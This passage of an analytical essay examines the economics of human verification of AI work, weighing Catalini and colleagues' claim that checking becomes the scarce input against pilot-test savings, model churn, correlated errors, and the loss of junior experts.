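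Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the harm or the spread of errors for agents in real use. They suggest estimating both by logging an agent's actions for a week and recording which ones did harm. A week may be enough to estimate h for common mistakes, but a wrong opening balance in January may not cause trouble until the annual accounts.

### Whether checking becomes the scarce part of the work

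*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that a shortage of human checking will eventually limit the whole economy. As computing power and data grow, AI does more tasks for less money, but checking the results still takes experts' time. In the paper's model, the cost of a check equals the expert's wage multiplied by the delay before the true result is known, divided by the expert's experience. A company can safely hand over a task if AI costs less than a worker and the check costs less than the company is willing to spend on safety. If AI is cheap but the check is too expensive, the company has a reason to skip the check, especially when other people bear the losses, as welfare recipients did under Robodebt.

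Part of this argument is true by definition. Catalini and colleagues consider human verification scarce, but they count a check as execution once someone makes it measurable, for example by writing an automated software test. Their definition therefore excludes automated tests, the most obvious counterexample to their claim. A more useful question is whether companies will need more hours of human checking as AI does more of the work.

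Companies may need far fewer expert reviews for repetitive tasks. In Cho and Sun's experiment, 5,000 judgements were usually enough to justify releasing a quarter of the answers without review. At that rate, a company would save as many reviews as the test required after 20,000 questions, and at a million questions a year it would save 250,000 reviews annually. If its experts already review every answer, the test may add little work beyond recording their verdicts. Experts' time then limits how many kinds of task the company can hand over, rather than how many tasks.

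The saving is smaller if the models change often. A company that tests four new versions a year with 5,000 judgements each needs 20,000 judgements. With fewer than 80,000 questions a year, testing would take more reviews than the company saved. Better models need fewer test judgements if their error rates are well below the tolerance, but their remaining errors may be harder to find. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that weak models often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which AI checkers catch easily. Stronger models make fewer of these. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make errors that are more alike. Both results suggest that AI checkers will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, even if there are fewer errors overall.

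Catalini and colleagues probably exaggerate the cost of waiting for results. Their formula multiplies the delay by the expert's wage, on the reasoning that someone stays responsible for the outcome until it is known. But a long delay isn't necessarily expensive, though the evidence may be out of date by the time it arrives. In the Swedish screening trial, a registry recorded missed cancers over two years at little extra cost, without a radiologist spending that time watching for them.

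Their argument is stronger for decisions that a company makes only a few times. Nobody can draw a random sample of 59 corporate strategies and have experts mark them right or wrong. A second AI can criticise a strategy and may well improve it, but it can't show how often strategies that pass its review succeed. The same problem arises when predicting a new product's effect on teenagers.

The supply of experts may also shrink, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". People learn to check work partly by doing it, so a company that gives all its routine invoices to AI may have nobody in ten years who can recognise a bad one. In their model, expertise grows with study and practice and fades over time, and study can't fully replace practice. Each company also has a reason to leave training to others, because trained employees can take jobs elsewhere.

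The evidence for this is still limited. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mostly replaced people's work instead of assisting with it, which fits the theory. The study shows that companies employ fewer beginners, but it doesn't show a shortage of competent checkers, which would take years to appear.

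Catalini and colleagues propose replacing the lost work with simulated practice. The pilot tests could supply some of that practice. A junior accountant could judge the same answers as the experts without seeing their verdicts, then discuss any disagreements with them. Her judgements wouldn't count towards the test, but they would show the company how many errors she misses before it relies on her to find them.
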